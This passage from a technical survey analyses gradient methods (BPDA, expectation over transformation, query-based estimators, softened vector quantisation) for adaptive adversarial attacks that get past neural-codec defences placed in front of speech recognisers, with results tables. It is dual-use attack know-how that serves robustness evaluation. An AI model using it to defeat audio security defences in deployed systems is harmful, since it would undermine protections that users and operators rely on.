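4. Treat that as the gradient with respect to δ, and take an ordinary PGD step.

In symbols, the approximation is

∇L(f(C(x + δ)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = C(x + δ)

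Non-adaptive PGD uses the gradient of the same recogniser but evaluates it at x + δ, so the codec affects this version of BPDA only by changing the point at which the attacker takes the gradient.

The general form of BPDA replaces a layer that lacks useful gradients with a similar differentiable function, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on both passes was either completely ineffective or many times less effective, depending on the defence. Because BPDA keeps the real layer on the forward pass, the attacker always measures the loss of the actual target system. Each step is still slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps.

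Functions other than the identity can also stand in for a defence on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. Its designers' own attack, built for this discrete input, left an ordinarily trained classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0% within the same budget.

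In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treating the defence as the identity when computing gradients was enough to break JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, the nearest image counterparts to an audio codec. Seven of the nine defences the paper examined relied on unusable gradients, and its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

### Two places to put the identity in a neural codec

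An attacker can replace the whole codec with the identity, as in the four steps above, or replace only the quantiser. The two choices give different gradients:

- whole codec: ∇L ≈ g
- quantiser only: ∇L ≈ J_Eᵀ J_Gᵀ g

Treating the whole codec as the identity takes little compute, needs no gradients from the codec, and can be implemented just as easily for MP3 or Opus. The alternative is to treat only the quantiser as the identity, which means passing the gradient back through the real decoder, copying it across the quantiser, and passing it through the real encoder.

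Replacing the whole codec assumes that a change to an input sample makes the same change to the corresponding output sample. Neural codecs give little reason to expect that. Write the codec's output as C(x) = x + d(x), where d(x) is the distortion it adds. A perturbation then changes the output by

C(x + δ) − C(x) = δ + [d(x + δ) − d(x)]

Treating the codec as the identity keeps δ and drops the bracketed term. This is reasonable if the distortion is small compared with δ, or if it hardly changes when the attacker adds δ. But a codec at 4.5 kbps distorts speech heavily. At ε = 0.001, EnCodec lowered the PESQ score more than the attack did, although a quality score is only indirect evidence about the waveform.

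The error can even reverse the attacker's steps. Suppose a codec rebuilds a 1,000 Hz tone half a cycle late, which is eight samples at 16,000 samples a second. A listener would probably notice nothing, but the output tone now falls wherever the input tone rises. Treating the codec as the identity therefore gives every component of the gradient the wrong sign for that part of the sound.

Replacing only the quantiser avoids this error, because J_E and J_G capture how the real networks respond, including any shift in timing. This still assumes that the quantised vector changes smoothly with the encoder's output, when it actually stays constant and then jumps.

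The one-number quantiser from earlier, with codebooks {-1, 0, 1} and {-0.3, 0, 0.3}, shows how the straight-through estimator can mislead an attacker. Suppose the loss as a function of the quantised value z is ℓ(z) = 1 − (z − 0.8)², which peaks at z = 0.8. If the encoder outputs 0.80, the quantised value is 0.7 and the loss is 0.99. The slope of ℓ at 0.7 is +0.2, so an attacker using the estimator pushes the encoder's output up. The quantised value stays at 0.7 until the encoder's output passes 0.85, then jumps to 1.0, beyond the peak, and the loss falls to 0.96. The slope is correct at 0.7, but the attacker can't follow it in small steps because the quantiser has no output between 0.7 and 1.0.

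The straight-through gradient also carries no information about where the boundaries are, so it does not distinguish a code that is about to flip from one that is far from any boundary. In RVQ, for example, applying the identity at each stage gives the first stage a slope of 1, so the residual e − q₁ has a slope of 1 − 1 = 0 and every later stage contributes nothing. The total slope is 1 whether there are two codebooks or 32. Adding codebooks changes the point at which the attacker evaluates the decoder and recogniser, but not the surrogate for the quantiser.

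With DAC, the attacker should keep the projection to fewer dimensions and replace only the lookup that follows it with the identity. Otherwise the gradient will include directions that the projection throws away.

Earlier results suggested that the identity could fail on audio compression. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 input transformations in front of systems that identify who is speaking. BPDA with the identity overcame simple rounding of the samples and variable-bit-rate compression, but not constant-bit-rate codecs such as Opus. The BPDA result alone doesn't show whether those codecs are hard to attack or the identity is a poor surrogate for them.

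### Averaging over random noise

Researchers often combine BPDA with expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make objects that would fool an image classifier from any angle. At each step, they sampled random viewpoints, lighting and other changes, differentiated through each one, and followed the average gradient. One result was a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

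The same method suits defences that randomise their input. The attacker cannot know which random transformation t the defence will apply, so they maximise the average loss, and they can compute its gradient by averaging:

∇ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)]

A codec with a fixed number of codebooks has no such randomness, since the same audio always gives the same output. The attacker adds some in order to smooth the loss. They draw Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ, add it before the codec, and maximise

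L_σ(δ) = E[L(f(C(x + δ + η)), y)]

Averaging the output over noisy inputs turns the quantiser's steps into slopes. In the one-number example, the output jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 as the input passes 0.5, and without noise the slope at 0.62 is zero. With noise of σ = 0.05, some samples around 0.62 fall below 0.5, and the average output has a slope of about 0.18 there and about 3.2 at the boundary. With σ = 0.01, the boundary is twelve standard deviations from 0.62 and the slope there is effectively zero again, so smoothing only helps when the noise is large enough to change some codes.

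To exploit these slopes, the attacker needs the gradient of L_σ, which averaging the gradients at the noisy samples does not provide. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients for smooth functions, but not for functions that jump. Here the loss changes only at jumps, so the true gradient at every noisy sample is zero and the average is zero too, even though L_σ slopes.

Using straight-through gradients gives a nonzero average, but it is still the wrong quantity. Return to the loss that peaks at 0.8, with the encoder's output at 0.80 and σ = 0.05. About 84% of the noisy samples stay below 0.85 and come out as 0.7, where the slope of ℓ is +0.2. The other 16% come out as 1.0, where it is −0.4. The average straight-through gradient is

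0.841 × 0.2 + 0.159 × (−0.4) ≈ +0.10

The true slope of the smoothed loss is the jump in loss, 0.96 − 0.99 = −0.03, times the density of the noise at the boundary, about 4.84, which gives about −0.15. The straight-through average is +0.10, so an attacker following it would increase the input, which would lower the smoothed loss. Taking more noise samples would only estimate the +0.10 more precisely.

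If a quantiser has evenly spaced levels and the noise is uniform and exactly one cell wide, the average output equals the input, so the identity gives the correct gradient of that average. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* makes the more general point that a surrogate gradient can approximate the true gradient of a network with a matching kind of noise. But a learned RVQ has uneven cells, which Gaussian noise on the waveform does not match. Even if the average output did equal the input, the loss at the average output would generally differ from the average loss.

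### A gradient that does not need derivatives of the codec

The attacker can estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss correctly from loss values alone. Let ℓ(δ) now be the loss of the whole defended system at perturbation δ, jumps and all, and let p be the density of the Gaussian noise. With v = δ + η,

L_σ(δ) = ∫ ℓ(v) p(v − δ) dv

In this form δ appears only in the density, which is smooth. Differentiating a Gaussian density gives

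∇_δ p(v − δ) = p(v − δ) · (v − δ)/σ²

Put this back into the integral and replace v − δ with η:

∇L_σ(δ) = E[ℓ(δ + η) · η/σ²]

So the attacker adds noise, runs the real codec and recogniser forwards, and records the loss. They multiply each noise vector by its loss, divide by σ², and average the results. Noise that raises the loss gets more weight, so the average tends to point towards higher loss. For the one-number example, the formula gives the correct answer of −0.15.

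Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this estimator against image classifiers that returned only scores. They tried each noise vector together with its negative, which reduces the variance. In the notation here, each pair contributes

[ℓ(δ + η) − ℓ(δ − η)] · η/(2σ²)

The part of the loss common to both cancels, leaving only the difference that the noise made.

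The drawback is that an accurate estimate needs many noise pairs. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 values to change. If the smoothed loss is roughly linear over the range of the noise, an estimate from K pairs has a typical cosine similarity of about √(K/160,000) with the true gradient, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Eight pairs give 0.007, and reaching even 0.1 takes about 1,600 pairs per step. Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attacks on an undefended image classifier succeeded 99.2% of the time and needed a median of 11,550 queries per image.

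An attacker with white-box access might still prefer a biased surrogate. *MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports that it works well in practice, although an unbiased method clearly beat it on some tasks. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) also found it effective despite the bias. Bias does little harm if the surrogate gradient points mostly in the right direction, but this has to be checked for a codec.

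The gradient-free estimator is unbiased for the smoothed loss, but the deployed codec receives no added noise, so the experimenter still has to test the finished perturbation without noise. Reducing σ brings the smoothed loss closer to the unsmoothed one, but the estimates become noisier and fewer samples cross a boundary.

### The attack on neural codecs

Prescott and colleagues used BPDA with EOT as their first adaptive attack, treating the whole codec as the identity when computing gradients. At each of 100 steps, they passed eight copies of the audio with added noise (σ = 0.001) through the real codec and averaged the gradients. This required 800 codec passes per recording at each budget, so they used 500 recordings instead of the 1,000 in their PGD experiments. The codecs ran at the same matched bitrates as before.

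| Defence | Whisper, ε = 0.005 | Whisper, ε = 0.01 | Whisper, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 59.15% ± 2.32 | 104.69% ± 17.20 | 107.46% ± 14.08 |
| Opus | 21.87% ± 1.89 | 32.57% ± 2.11 | 55.08% ± 9.59 |
| EnCodec | 7.10% ± 1.00 | 11.15% ± 1.33 | 24.66% ± 1.88 |
| DAC | 7.03% ± 1.12 | 8.70% ± 1.16 | 16.09% ± 1.79 |
| Mimi | 7.04% ± 1.03 | 10.77% ± 1.30 | 23.15% ± 1.81 |

At face value, the neural codecs' results are excellent. At ε = 0.005, they keep Whisper's WER within two percentage points of the 5.25% it gets on clean audio with no codec. In the first version of the paper, Prescott and colleagues concluded that the neural codecs' advantage persisted under adaptive attack.

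That version also reported non-adaptive PGD at ε = 0.01, and the comparison is awkward. The table below gives WERs with 95% confidence intervals, which for PGD were calculated from the first version's standard errors.

| Defence, ε = 0.01 | Whisper, PGD | Whisper, BPDA+EOT | wav2vec 2.0, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 29.50% ± 1.53 | 104.69% ± 17.20 | 23.30% ± 1.18 | 24.15% ± 1.68 |
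| Opus | 40.47% ± 1.51 | 32.57% ± 2.11 | 38.77% ± 1.41 | 29.94% ± 1.94 |
| EnCodec | 38.96% ± 1.35 | 11.15% ± 1.33 | 11.68% ± 0.78 | 10.01% ± 1.10 |
| DAC | 26.91% ± 1.27 | 8.70% ± 1.16 | 10.84% ± 0.76 | 7.76% ± 0.98 |
| Mimi | 32.06% ± 1.23 | 10.77% ± 1.30 | 10.21% ± 0.73 | 7.81% ± 0.91 |

With a neural codec in front of Whisper, PGD, which ignored the codec, did about three times as much damage as BPDA+EOT, which took it into account. An adaptive attacker should never do worse, because they can always submit the perturbation that PGD found, which lies within the same budget. BPDA+EOT therefore did not get near the true maximum of the adaptive problem.

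The PGD figures come from 1,000 recordings and the BPDA+EOT figures from 500, so some of the gap may reflect which recordings were included. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap for the three neural codecs on Whisper, where the differences are 18 to 28 points, more than 20 times their standard errors. The two versions of the paper also agree where they overlap. Undefended Whisper has a WER of 82.06% under PGD in one and 82.09% in the other, and the BPDA+EOT results at ε = 0.02 are the same in both. Sampling matters more for wav2vec 2.0, where the gaps with neural codecs are only 2 to 3 points and EnCodec's intervals overlap.

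Another possible explanation is that BPDA+EOT raised the loss without changing many words, since attackers maximise the loss rather than WER. Prescott and colleagues checked the loss in the current version of their paper. Under BPDA+EOT it changed only modestly, even at large budgets. It changed much more under SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the hard choice of the nearest codebook entry with a softened one. They therefore treat BPDA+EOT as a baseline that can under-optimise through RVQ, not as a final estimate of robustness.

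The attack was weak, but its gradients must have contained some useful information. Random noise passed through a neural codec gave about the same WER as clean speech, while BPDA+EOT at ε = 0.02 raised Whisper's WER with EnCodec to 24.66%. At ε = 0.01, however, the attack's WER through EnCodec was 11.15%, about the same as the 10.53% that non-adaptive PGD had reached with a tenth of the perturbation budget.

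One plausible reason is that the gradients kept changing direction. Small changes to the audio can flip many codes, so the fine detail of the codec's output waveform, where the attacker takes the gradient, may change from one step to the next. If the gradient at a sample keeps the same sign, steps of ε/40 move that sample's perturbation from zero to the limit of ε in 40 steps. If the sign is random at each step, 100 steps typically move it only about √100 × ε/40, or ε/4. Non-adaptive PGD takes its gradient at x + δ, which changes very little between steps. Measuring how well successive gradients agree would test this explanation.

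In the first version of the paper, Prescott and colleagues checked the attack's settings by varying the number of noisy copies from 1 to 8 and σ from 0.0005 to 0.01, and by running up to 500 steps. WER changed by less than 2%. But every run used the same identity surrogate, and if that surrogate gives gradients that point the wrong way, extra samples and steps cannot be expected to correct them.

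With MP3 in front of Whisper, by contrast, the adaptive attack was far stronger than PGD. The wide interval at ε = 0.01 does not explain the difference, because at half that budget BPDA+EOT already produced a WER of 59.15% ± 2.32, twice what PGD achieved at ε = 0.01. The identity may suit MP3 better because MP3 encodes an approximation of the waveform itself. Since the attack was effective against MP3 but not against the neural codecs, the huge gap between them in the first table is partly due to a difference in attack strength and cannot be used to measure how much more robust neural codecs are. With both recognisers, Opus defended better against BPDA+EOT than against PGD, which fits the failure that Chen and colleagues saw in speaker recognition.

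Image defences have shown the same pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under the designers' own white-box attack but 67% on images built to fool a different model, which should not happen if the white-box attack works properly. BPDA with the ramp surrogate reduced accuracy to 30%.

Diffusion purification is a closer parallel to neural codecs because it also rebuilds its input with a learned model. It adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked one such defence, DiffPure, in two ways at the same budget. The classifier's accuracy was 81.90% when they treated purification as the identity, and 47.98% when they computed gradients through a surrogate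 version of the purification process. With two other purification methods, accuracy was also more than 30 points lower under the second attack. Treating the purification model as the identity leaves most of what it does out of the gradients.

The surrogate used by Prescott and colleagues skipped the encoder and decoder as well as the quantiser, so their experiment does not show whether the failure came from the waveform mismatch, the flat cells, or both. Running the quantiser-only version on the same recordings would help to separate these causes, because it keeps the real encoder and decoder and approximates only the nearest-entry choice.

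## Differentiating through a softened quantiser

The quantiser is the only part of a neural codec without a useful gradient, so an attacker can keep the real encoder and decoder and approximate only the quantiser. SoftVQ-PGD, the second adaptive attack that Prescott and colleagues ran, does this by blending codebook entries instead of picking one. The blend changes smoothly with the input, so it gives the attacker a usable gradient.

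### From the nearest entry to a weighted average

At each RVQ stage, the real quantiser picks the codebook entry nearest to the residual r. SoftVQ-PGD instead gives every entry e_j a weight that depends on its squared distance from r:

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖²/τ) / Σ_l exp(−‖r − e_l‖²/τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the nearest entry always gets the largest. The temperature τ controls how much larger. As τ approaches 0, the nearest entry takes all the weight and the real quantiser returns, while a large τ spreads the weight over many entries. The softened output is the weighted average

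Q̃(r) = Σ_j w_j e_j

and the next stage receives r − Q̃(r) as its residual. After N stages, the attacker adds up the averages, runs the decoder and the recogniser, and backpropagates the loss all the way to the waveform. The rest of the step is ordinary PGD, with the same step size and random start as in the other attacks.

Over the 100 steps, τ falls linearly from about 1.0 to 0.1. Prescott and colleagues then score the finished perturbation on the real codec, with its hard choices. They use the softened codec only to find the perturbation, so any WER the attack achieves is that of the actual defended system.

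Unlike BPDA, SoftVQ-PGD uses the softened codec on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Using an approximation on both passes had made attacks on image defences much weaker. Lowering τ during the attack should limit this problem by making the softened codec behave increasingly like the real one.

The idea comes from training compressors. Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*, used the same weighted average to train an image compressor through its quantiser, gradually hardening the choices. Their "hardness" parameter is 1/τ.

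### The gradient of the average

The Jacobian of the softened quantiser has a simple form. Write ē for the current average Q̃(r), and start with the logarithm of a weight:

log w_j = −‖r − e_j‖²/τ − log Σ_l exp(−‖r − e_l‖²/τ)

The gradient of the first term is −2(r − e_j)/τ. The gradient of the second is the weighted average of 2(r − e_l)/τ over all entries, which is 2(r − ē)/τ. Adding them cancels r and leaves 2(e_j − ē)/τ. Since the gradient of w_j is w_j times the gradient of its logarithm,

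∇w_j = (2/τ) w_j (e_j − ē)

Multiplying each of these by its entry e_j and summing gives the Jacobian of Q̃:

J = (2/τ) Σ_j w_j (e_j − ē)(e_j − ē)ᵀ

Subtracting ē in the first bracket does not change the sum, because the weighted deviations from an average add up to zero. The sum is the covariance matrix of the codebook vectors under the current weights. The quantiser therefore passes back a strong gradient when the weight is split between entries that lie far apart, and almost none when one entry dominates.

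Suppose that two entries, a and b, hold nearly all the weight, in shares w and 1 − w. Then

J ≈ (2/τ) w(1 − w)(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ

The softened gradient keeps only the component along the line from a to b, the direction that determines which of the two is chosen, whereas the straight-through estimator treats every direction alike. The factor w(1 − w) is largest at the boundary between the two cells, so the attacker can also use the softened gradient to identify codes that are close to flipping.

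For the whole RVQ, note that the softened outputs add up to the encoder's output minus the final residual. Each stage multiplies a small change in the residual by I − J_k, where I is the identity matrix. The total Jacobian is therefore

J_total = I − (I − J_N) ⋯ (I − J₁)

Setting every J_k to 0 gives the real quantiser's zero gradient, while setting them all to I gives the straight-through estimator. With softened stages, the overall gradient depends on the codebooks and on the residual's position relative to their entries.

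### The one-number quantiser, softened

If the encoder outputs 0.62 to the earlier quantiser with codebooks {-1, 0, 1} and {-0.3, 0, 0.3}, the first stage at τ = 1 gives weights of 0.53 to the entry 1, 0.42 to 0 and 0.04 to −1. Their average is about 0.49 and their variance is 0.34, so the slope is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. At τ = 0.1, the weight on the entry 1 rises to 0.92.

| Encoder output 0.62 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | Real quantiser |
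|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage output | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1 |
| First-stage slope | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Residual passed on | 0.13 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Second-stage output | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.3 |
| Final output | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Slope of the whole quantiser | 0.72 | 1.3 | 0 |

Unlike the real quantiser, the softened one has a usable slope at 0.62. But lowering τ shrinks the gradient wherever the encoder's output is far from a cell boundary. With τ = 0.1, the entry 0 has only 0.03% of the first stage's weight at 0.9, and the slope there is about 0.007. At the boundary, 0.5, the slope is 5, more than 700 times as large.

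PGD partly makes up for this because it uses only the sign of the gradient. A slope of 0.007 moves an audio sample as far as a slope of 5, provided nothing else affects that sample. In a real codec, however, each sample influences several codes, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. Codes near a boundary will dominate that sum, which helps the attack if flipping them changes the words but misdirects it if they carry inaudible detail. Agustsson and colleagues encountered the same steep slopes when they used softened quantisation to compress a neural network's weights. To deal with values caught between two entries, they switched to hard choices for the last part of training.

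Softening also distorts the residual passed between stages. At τ = 1, the soft first stage passes on 0.13, whereas the real codec would pass on −0.38. The second codebook's nearest entry to 0.13 is 0, but the real codec selects −0.3. Early in the attack, the second stage's gradient is therefore computed at the wrong residual. The error carries through to every later stage, which could matter a good deal with 32 codebooks. At τ = 0.1, the residual is −0.30, which is close enough for the second stage to favour the right entry.

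The temperature can determine whether the attacker moves in the right direction. Suppose the loss is ℓ(z) = 1 − (z − 0.8)², as in the previous section, and the encoder's output is 0.80. The real quantised value, 0.7, already gives the highest loss this quantiser can produce, but the straight-through estimator pushes the encoder's output up and out of the cell for 0.7. Softening with τ = 1 also pushes it up, because the softened value is only 0.63 and the loss seems to rise with the encoder's output. With τ = 0.1, the softened value is 0.85 and the gradient is about −0.07, so the attacker lowers the encoder's output until it settles near 0.72, inside the cell for 0.7.

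### Choosing a temperature schedule

An attack that starts at a low temperature has little gradient to follow, but if the temperature is still high at the end, the attack has been optimised against the softened codec instead of the real one. Agustsson and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in training. If the choices harden too fast, the gradients vanish before the network has learned much, but if they harden too slowly, the network can learn to undo the softening and rely on information that the hard quantiser will destroy. An attacker can't retrain the codec, but can make an equivalent mistake by finding a perturbation that relies on in-between values, such as 0.51 in the table, which the real codec never outputs.

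SoftVQ-PGD's linear schedule leaves little time to correct such mistakes. The temperature is below 0.2 for only about the last 11 of the 100 steps. At ε/40 per step, a sample can move by at most 0.28ε in that time, while the allowed range is 2ε wide. If the temperature fell by the same percentage at each step instead, it would be below 0.2 for about 30 steps. Agustsson and colleagues used a schedule like this to compress network weights, raising the hardness by 0.1% per step. For images, they measured the gap between the reconstruction errors with soft and hard choices, and adjusted the hardness to close that gap at a planned rate. An attacker could do the same with the recogniser's loss. If the loss through the softened codec keeps rising while the loss through the real one stays flat, the temperature is too high.

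The effect of a given τ also depends on the codec, because τ is compared with squared distances. If every vector in the one-number example were ten times larger, τ would have to be 100 times larger to produce the same weights. With codebook {-10, 0, 10}, an input of 6.2 and τ = 1, the first stage's slope is below 10⁻⁸. The attack would start with an almost hard quantiser, and rounding errors could soon swamp the remaining gradient.

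DAC may have the opposite problem. It scales vectors to unit length before comparing them, so no squared distance can exceed 4. If the softened version measures distance this way, then at τ = 1 each of the 1,023 other entries gets at least e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the weight of a perfect match. Even a perfect match would then get no more than about 5% of the total weight, so an attack on DAC would begin with a very blurred average.

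Later RVQ stages are also usually blurrier than earlier ones, because their residuals are smaller. At τ = 1, the second stage in the example above gives its three entries nearly equal weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

Prescott and colleagues used the same untuned schedule for every codec and depth, and they acknowledge that their results are not worst-case estimates over schedules. A codec may do relatively well against SoftVQ-PGD only because the schedule doesn't suit the size of its vectors, so the attack is an unreliable basis for ranking codecs.

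### What the attack did to codec defences

The researchers ran SoftVQ-PGD on 500 recordings, the same number as for BPDA+EOT, and at all nine RVQ depths. It adds no random noise, so each step needs one pass through the codec instead of the eight that BPDA+EOT needs. This let them run it at all five budgets, from 0.0001 to 0.02, though they limited BPDA+EOT to the largest three.

On average across codecs and depths, SoftVQ-PGD moved the loss much more than BPDA+EOT did for both recognisers. The comparison is not clear-cut, because SoftVQ-PGD optimises the loss through the softened codec, which allows in-between outputs, and some of its progress may disappear when the hard quantiser is restored.

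The WERs are better evidence because they come from the real codec. At ε = 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally produced a higher WER than non-adaptive PGD or BPDA+EOT, and a substantially higher one at shallow and intermediate depths. Prescott and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the trends are clearer than the exact differences. Even so, the results confirm that BPDA+EOT's WERs were low largely because the attack was weak.

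Intermediate depths often did best under non-adaptive PGD, but they largely lost this advantage under SoftVQ-PGD. WER often fell or levelled off as the codec used more codebooks. This pattern varied between combinations, and Prescott and colleagues name DAC in front of Whisper as an exception.

A plausible explanation for the change is that an attacker who optimises through the codec looks for perturbations that survive at whatever depth the operator has chosen. If they succeed at every depth, the main remaining variable is the damage the codec does to the speech, and that damage shrinks as codebooks are added. Shallow codecs also have large cells, so each code the attacker flips changes the audio more.

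A falling SoftVQ-PGD curve at large depths does not show that deeper codecs are safer, because it might partly reflect the attack getting worse at handling long chains of softened stages. Adding codebooks should make the defended system more like undefended Whisper, which is highly vulnerable to PGD. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on ordinary PGD, so a fair curve would use the most harmful perturbation found by any of the attacks for each recording at each depth. If PGD does more harm than SoftVQ-PGD in deep codecs, that curve could rise again at large depths, and an intermediate depth might still be the safest.

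### Was it the softening that helped?

Prescott and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to its use of the distances between codebook entries, where BPDA+EOT uses the identity. That may be right, but the two attacks differ in several other ways:

| Attack | Codec on the forward pass | Gradient across the quantiser | Gradients through encoder and decoder | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA+EOT | real | whole codec treated as identity | no | yes |
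| SoftVQ-PGD | softened | from the weighted average | yes | no |
| Quantiser-only straight-through | real | identity | yes | no |

The most serious alternative explanation for SoftVQ-PGD beating BPDA+EOT is that it differentiates through the encoder and decoder. This avoids the timing errors caused by treating the whole codec as the identity, and might have been enough to beat BPDA+EOT even if the softened quantiser were no better than a straight-through estimator.

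The quantiser-only attack in the last row is the control that would help separate these explanations. If it matched SoftVQ-PGD, the softening would be unnecessary, but if it did no better than BPDA+EOT, the softening would account for most of SoftVQ-PGD's advantage. Prescott and colleagues did not include this attack, and nobody appears to have published it for a codec defence in front of a speech recogniser.

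Two recent audio attacks are related, but neither softens the quantiser. The attack in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* uses a straight-through estimator for Opus and perturbs EnCodec's continuous representation directly. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) also targets the continuous features before any quantiser, because hard quantisation is constant within each cell.

One obstacle may be practical. According to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), the official releases of many neural codecs switch on the straight-through estimator only in training mode. Training mode can also update the codebooks or randomly drop quantiser stages, which would change the defence during an attack. To train watermarks that survive compression, the watermarking researchers modified the code of EnCodec, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer so that gradients pass through while the weights stay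 frozen. They released the code, so much of the software for the missing control already exists.

Other watermarking work has used related approximations. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) copies the gradient from the decoded waveform to the input waveform, which is BPDA with the whole codec treated as the identity in the backward pass. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) leaves RVQ out during training and runs only EnCodec's encoder and decoder. An attack that left out RVQ in the same way, but was scored on the full codec, would be another informative control, since it would show how well an attack can do using gradients from only the encoder and decoder.

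The closest evidence, from image models, suggests that an attack using a straight-through approximation only for the quantiser can be very strong. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) used this approximation, with real gradients for everything else, to attack models that process images as sequences of discrete codes. With each pixel change limited to 2/255 of the full brightness range, one classifier's accuracy on a ten-class image set fell from 99.2% to 0%. The accuracy of a second classifier, built on a different tokeniser, fell from 93.6% to 2.6%.

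These models classify the codes without decoding them into an image. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested a layout much closer to a codec defence. A tokeniser encodes, quantises and decodes a medical scan, and a diagnostic classifier then classifies the result. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. For all four tokenisers, an attack through the full chain reduced the average AUC from between 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.013 or less.

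They also retrained parts of the tokenisers as defences and attacked those using a straight-through estimator only at the quantisation step. AUC dropped to approximately zero for the three tokenisers with learned codebooks. The fourth, which rounds to fixed levels, kept an AUC of up to 0.781 on two of the three sets of scans. The experiments used at most 256 images per set and have no confidence intervals, but drops this large are clear without precise statistics.

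Restoring the encoder and decoder gradients therefore probably accounts for a good part of SoftVQ-PGD's advantage. The image results don't show how much, because none of those tokenisers passes a residual from one codebook to the next and neither study compared the straight-through estimator with a softened quantiser. The one-number example also shows that softening can give a gradient in the right direction when the straight-through estimator gives one in the wrong direction, so both explanations could be partly true.

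Running the missing control would tell the next person to test a codec which gradient to use.

### Other ways to relax a quantiser

*Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already used softened codebook choices to attack image search. The systems it attacked split an image's feature vector into parts and quantise them in parallel, each with its own codebook, so no residual passes between them. The attack weights the codebook entries by how well they align with the feature vector, with no adjustable temperature. It then pushes the whole set of weights as far as possible from those of the original image, without ever averaging the entries.

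In one test with 16-bit codes, the search system's mean average precision was 81.0% on clean queries. An attack that moved the features and ignored the quantiser reduced it to 27.5%. Lowering the weight of the originally chosen entry reduced it to 13.7%, and disturbing all the weights reduced it to 12.3%. Feng and colleagues suggest that disturbing all the weights works better because an attack on the chosen entry alone may only switch the choice to a very similar one. All three attacks differentiate through the feature network, so missing network gradients can't explain why the two attacks on the weights did better. This gives some independent support for modelling the quantiser, though the attacks also differ in their objectives.

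Gumbel-softmax is a randomised version of the weighted average. It adds random noise to each entry's score before computing the weights, so the entry with the highest noisy score is a random draw from the softmax distribution. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) used it to attack language models that quantise their audio input. The attack selects a single entry on the forward pass, as the quantiser does in real use, and applies the soft weights only on the backward pass.

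That arrangement would suit RVQ. Without the random noise, the forward pass would run the real codec, and the second stage in the one-number example would receive the correct residual of −0.38 at any temperature. It would also follow BPDA's rule of measuring the loss on the actual defence. Comparing it with SoftVQ-PGD would show how much the wrong residuals weaken that attack.

Gumbel noise may make an attacker's gradients less useful. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) used a one-step gradient attack on networks that communicate through a relaxed discrete channel, and checked for this problem by also running the attack with an ordinary softmax at the same temperature. Training with τ = 0.1 made the networks more robust in these tests. However, a low temperature also flattens the gradient away from the boundaries, so a one-step attack could make the networks look more robust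 than they are.

*Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (2024) replaces the straight-through estimator in training with the rotation trick. This treats the quantiser as a rotation and rescaling that carries the encoder's output onto the chosen entry, and applies the same rotation and rescaling to the gradient. In one dimension, only the rescaling matters, so when the first stage turns 0.62 into 1, the slope is 1/0.62, or about 1.6.

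| First-stage gradient | Slope at 0.62 | Slope at 0.90 | Use as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0 | 0 | gives the attacker nothing |
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | image tokenisers |
| Weighted average, τ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | codec defences |
| Weighted average, τ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.007 | codec defences |
| Rotation trick | 1.6 | 1.1 | none known on a codec defence |

Far from the boundary at 0.5, the rotation trick keeps a substantial slope, while the sharp weighted average has almost none. But the rotation trick's slope depends on the ratio between the input and the chosen entry, and doesn't indicate which other entry is close to replacing it. The trick helps an encoder learn over millions of examples, but it may or may not help an attacker who has 100 steps to change one recording.

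Attackers can also build a separate differentiable approximation of the whole discrete step, as *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) did for models that convert images into tokens.

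## Perturbing the representation before it is quantised

An attacker can also avoid the quantiser's missing gradient, rather than approximate it, by targeting the encoder's continuous output just before the quantiser. Two kinds of attack work on such continuous representations.

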